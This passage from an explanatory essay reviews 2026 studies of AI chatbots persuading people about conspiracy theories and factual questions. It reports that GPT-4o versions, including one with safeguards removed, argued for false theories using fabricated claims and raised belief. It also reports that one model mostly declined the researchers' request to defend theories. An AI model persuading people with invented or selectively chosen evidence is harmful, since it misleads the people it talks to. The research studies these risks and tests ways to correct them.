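The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper because the researchers had found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. They still found a reduction in belief of about 20% and an effect two months later.

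*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, so they were not simply deferring to a machine. But because nearly all the evidence in the original conversations was true, the experiment could not show whether people were responding to truth or to convincing detail.

To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the method in both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's main factual claims that were clearly false.

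| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, it was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Participants rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger than those of the version arguing against the theory, and considered it no more biased.

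Instructing the model to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds but left the decrease almost unchanged, because the case against a false theory does not depend on invented facts. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model would not defend the theory and often argued against it. The instruction also weakened the model's case when it tried to defend the theory.

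This result helps explain why the political experiments and the original conspiracy experiment seem to conflict. In both, people changed their minds in response to specific, apparently relevant evidence from the persuader. That brought them closer to the truth when the evidence was sound, and could take them further from it when it wasn't.

Accurate evidence can mislead if the persuader selects it carefully. Someone defending the theory that governments secretly spray chemicals from planes to control people could truthfully mention that some governments spray clouds to make rain. The listener might not realise how little this supports the theory. The model told to be accurate still raised belief by 4.6 points, apparently in part by using true facts this way.

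Truth had some advantages in these experiments. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after hearing the case against a theory, compared with 7% after hearing the case for it. In a later experiment with four newer models, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post against it rose by 22 percentage points. Hearing the case for a theory had much less effect on whether people were willing to promote it. Nobody published the posts, but if people behave this way online, true corrections may spread further than false claims that are equally convincing in private.

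One of those newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to defend the theories and argued against them, lowering belief by 14 points. The others, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually defended them as the researchers asked. Whether persuasion favoured the truth therefore depended partly on the companies' choices, which listeners could not see.

### When people resist false claims

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) gives a clearer idea of when vigilance works. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with a correct answer, and then discussed some of their answers with an AI model that the researchers had assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

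The researchers combined 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its past record could not distort the comparison. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Arguing for the right answer gave it an estimated advantage of only about one percentage point with people who had been 50% confident in their own answer. The advantage was about 17 points with people who had been 90% confident, mainly because those who were confident and right were harder to mislead.

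This fits Mercier's account, because people can test a false claim against what they know about a subject, and those who are unsure have little to test it against. It is also consistent with discourse failure, since Pincione and Tesón argue that citizens have little reason to acquire such knowledge. Truth had no advantage when the model stated an answer without discussing it, so being able to question a persuader seems to help even when there is no opponent.

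Human persuaders convinced people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The gap was widest when persuaders had to argue against their own original answer, perhaps because people find it hard to defend something they don't believe. For AI models in the same experiment, the figures were 78% and 63%, although the difference between the human and AI gaps could be due to chance.

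People also had trouble learning that an adviser was unreliable. In one experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to four questions and then tried to talk people out of a correct answer they were very confident about. It succeeded 21% of the time when the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each question. Without this feedback it succeeded 48% of the time, no less often than a model that had been right on all four earlier questions, which succeeded 38% of the time. Voters seldom get such prompt feedback on political claims, and feedback on forecasts about 2100 will come too late for them to use.

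Warning people may reduce persuasion in general. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy questions in the study. But people who know that someone wants to persuade them still don't know whether the evidence is true, so a warning could also make them resist accurate arguments.

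Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested a correction after the model with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory. They told participants that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. In a similar experiment with the standard model, one person's belief in the chemical-spraying theory rose from 49% to 99% and then fell to 10%.

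The correction came immediately and with an admission of deception, neither of which a voter can expect after a campaign advert. An opposing advocate can rebut a false claim even if the persuader never admits to the deception. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after hearing two opposed advocates, but not after hearing only one. However, an opponent has to know which claims are false, and may have only a few minutes to answer a rival who can produce dozens of them.
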